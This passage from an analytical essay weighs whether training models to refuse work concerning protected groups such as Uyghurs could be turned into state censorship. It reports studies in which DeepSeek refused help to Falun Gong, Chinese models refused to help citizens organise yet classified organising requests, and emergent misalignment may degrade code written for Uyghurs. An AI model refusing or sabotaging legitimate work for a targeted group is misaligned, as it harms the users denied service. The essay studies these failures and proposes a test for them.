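These results suggest an objection to making a model's help depend on which people are being analysed. If a developer can train a model to refuse to profile Uyghurs to protect them, a government might use the same method to make models refuse to serve Uyghurs. The studies only partly support this objection, because they mostly didn't vary whose data the model analysed.

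| Study | What changed |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, both tests | Who the program was for, or where it would run |
| Liu and colleagues | Where a citizen wanted to act |
| Pan and Xu | The political topic, and the model's origin |
| Oversight Board | Which government or leader the user wanted to criticise |

The objection is strongest against a list of protected groups because such a list, like censorship, requires a model to recognise a group and then respond in a particular way. Frank found that models easily recognise politically sensitive subjects, and that their response depends on how their developer trained them. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, removed a Chinese model's political refusals while keeping its refusals of harmful requests, and could also make models refuse chosen subjects. A developer could use this ability for good or bad purposes.

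A Uyghur student whose diary a model won't translate may also be unable to tell whether the developer wanted to protect her or a government wanted to silence her, because the refusal is the same. DeepSeek's refusals show why it matters who chooses the groups. Most people would want a model to refuse to help Islamic State because of what it does, but DeepSeek also often refused to help Falun Gong, which China has banned.

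The objection is weaker against a rule that considers who has power over whom. Under such a rule, a model would refuse the police bureau and help a website run by Uyghurs, since the Uyghurs are the ones asking. Turning this into censorship would take more than adding a name to a list, because somebody would have to reverse the rule so that the model refused the group and helped the people who persecute it.

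Liu and colleagues also gave the four Chinese models the same political requests in Chinese and asked the models to classify how far each one involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused. Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, and only when the request was about mobilising people in China. So three models that often refused to help citizens organise were still willing to classify citizens' requests by how much they involved organising, which is something a censor would want.

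Chinese developers didn't need rules for protecting minorities to produce these restrictions, so Western developers wouldn't prevent such censorship by avoiding protective rules. Those who adopt such rules might still cause a milder version by accident. If CrowdStrike is right about emergent misalignment, a model that learns to treat the word "Uyghur" as a sign of danger could start doing worse work for Uyghurs, even if its developer meant to protect them.

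Some evidence counts against this worry. Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong in CrowdStrike's test, and Frank found that political sensitivity and ordinary safety were largely separate inside models from three of the four developers compared. They were closely linked for the fourth, so the risk may differ between models. A developer could test its own model by giving it CrowdStrike's 50 programming tasks before and after the protective training, with and without the words "run by Uyghurs". If the training made the code worse only when those words were included, it would be harming the people it was meant to protect.
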